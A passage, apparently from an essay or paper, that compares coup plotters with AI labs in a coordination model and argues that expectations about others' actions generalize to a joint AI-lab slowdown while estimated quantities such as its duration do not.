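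Coup plotters, like executives, have real stakes, secret information and rivals they cannot fully trust. Plotters risk prison or death if too few people join, however, whereas a lab that slows alone loses ground but can speed up again. In the model, k is much larger relative to b for the plotters, so they should need more confidence before they act. A coup is also over quickly, so its members do not have to keep cooperating for years while each is tempted to leave.

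The finding that generalizes best is that people's actions depend on what they expect others to do. It appears in Shurchkov's experiments, in the Shanghai groups and, less securely, in the AI race. The quantities generalize much less well. We cannot use these data to estimate how many months a quiet phase would last among four labs. Nor can we use the labs' own history, because they have not yet tried a long joint slowdown and failed.
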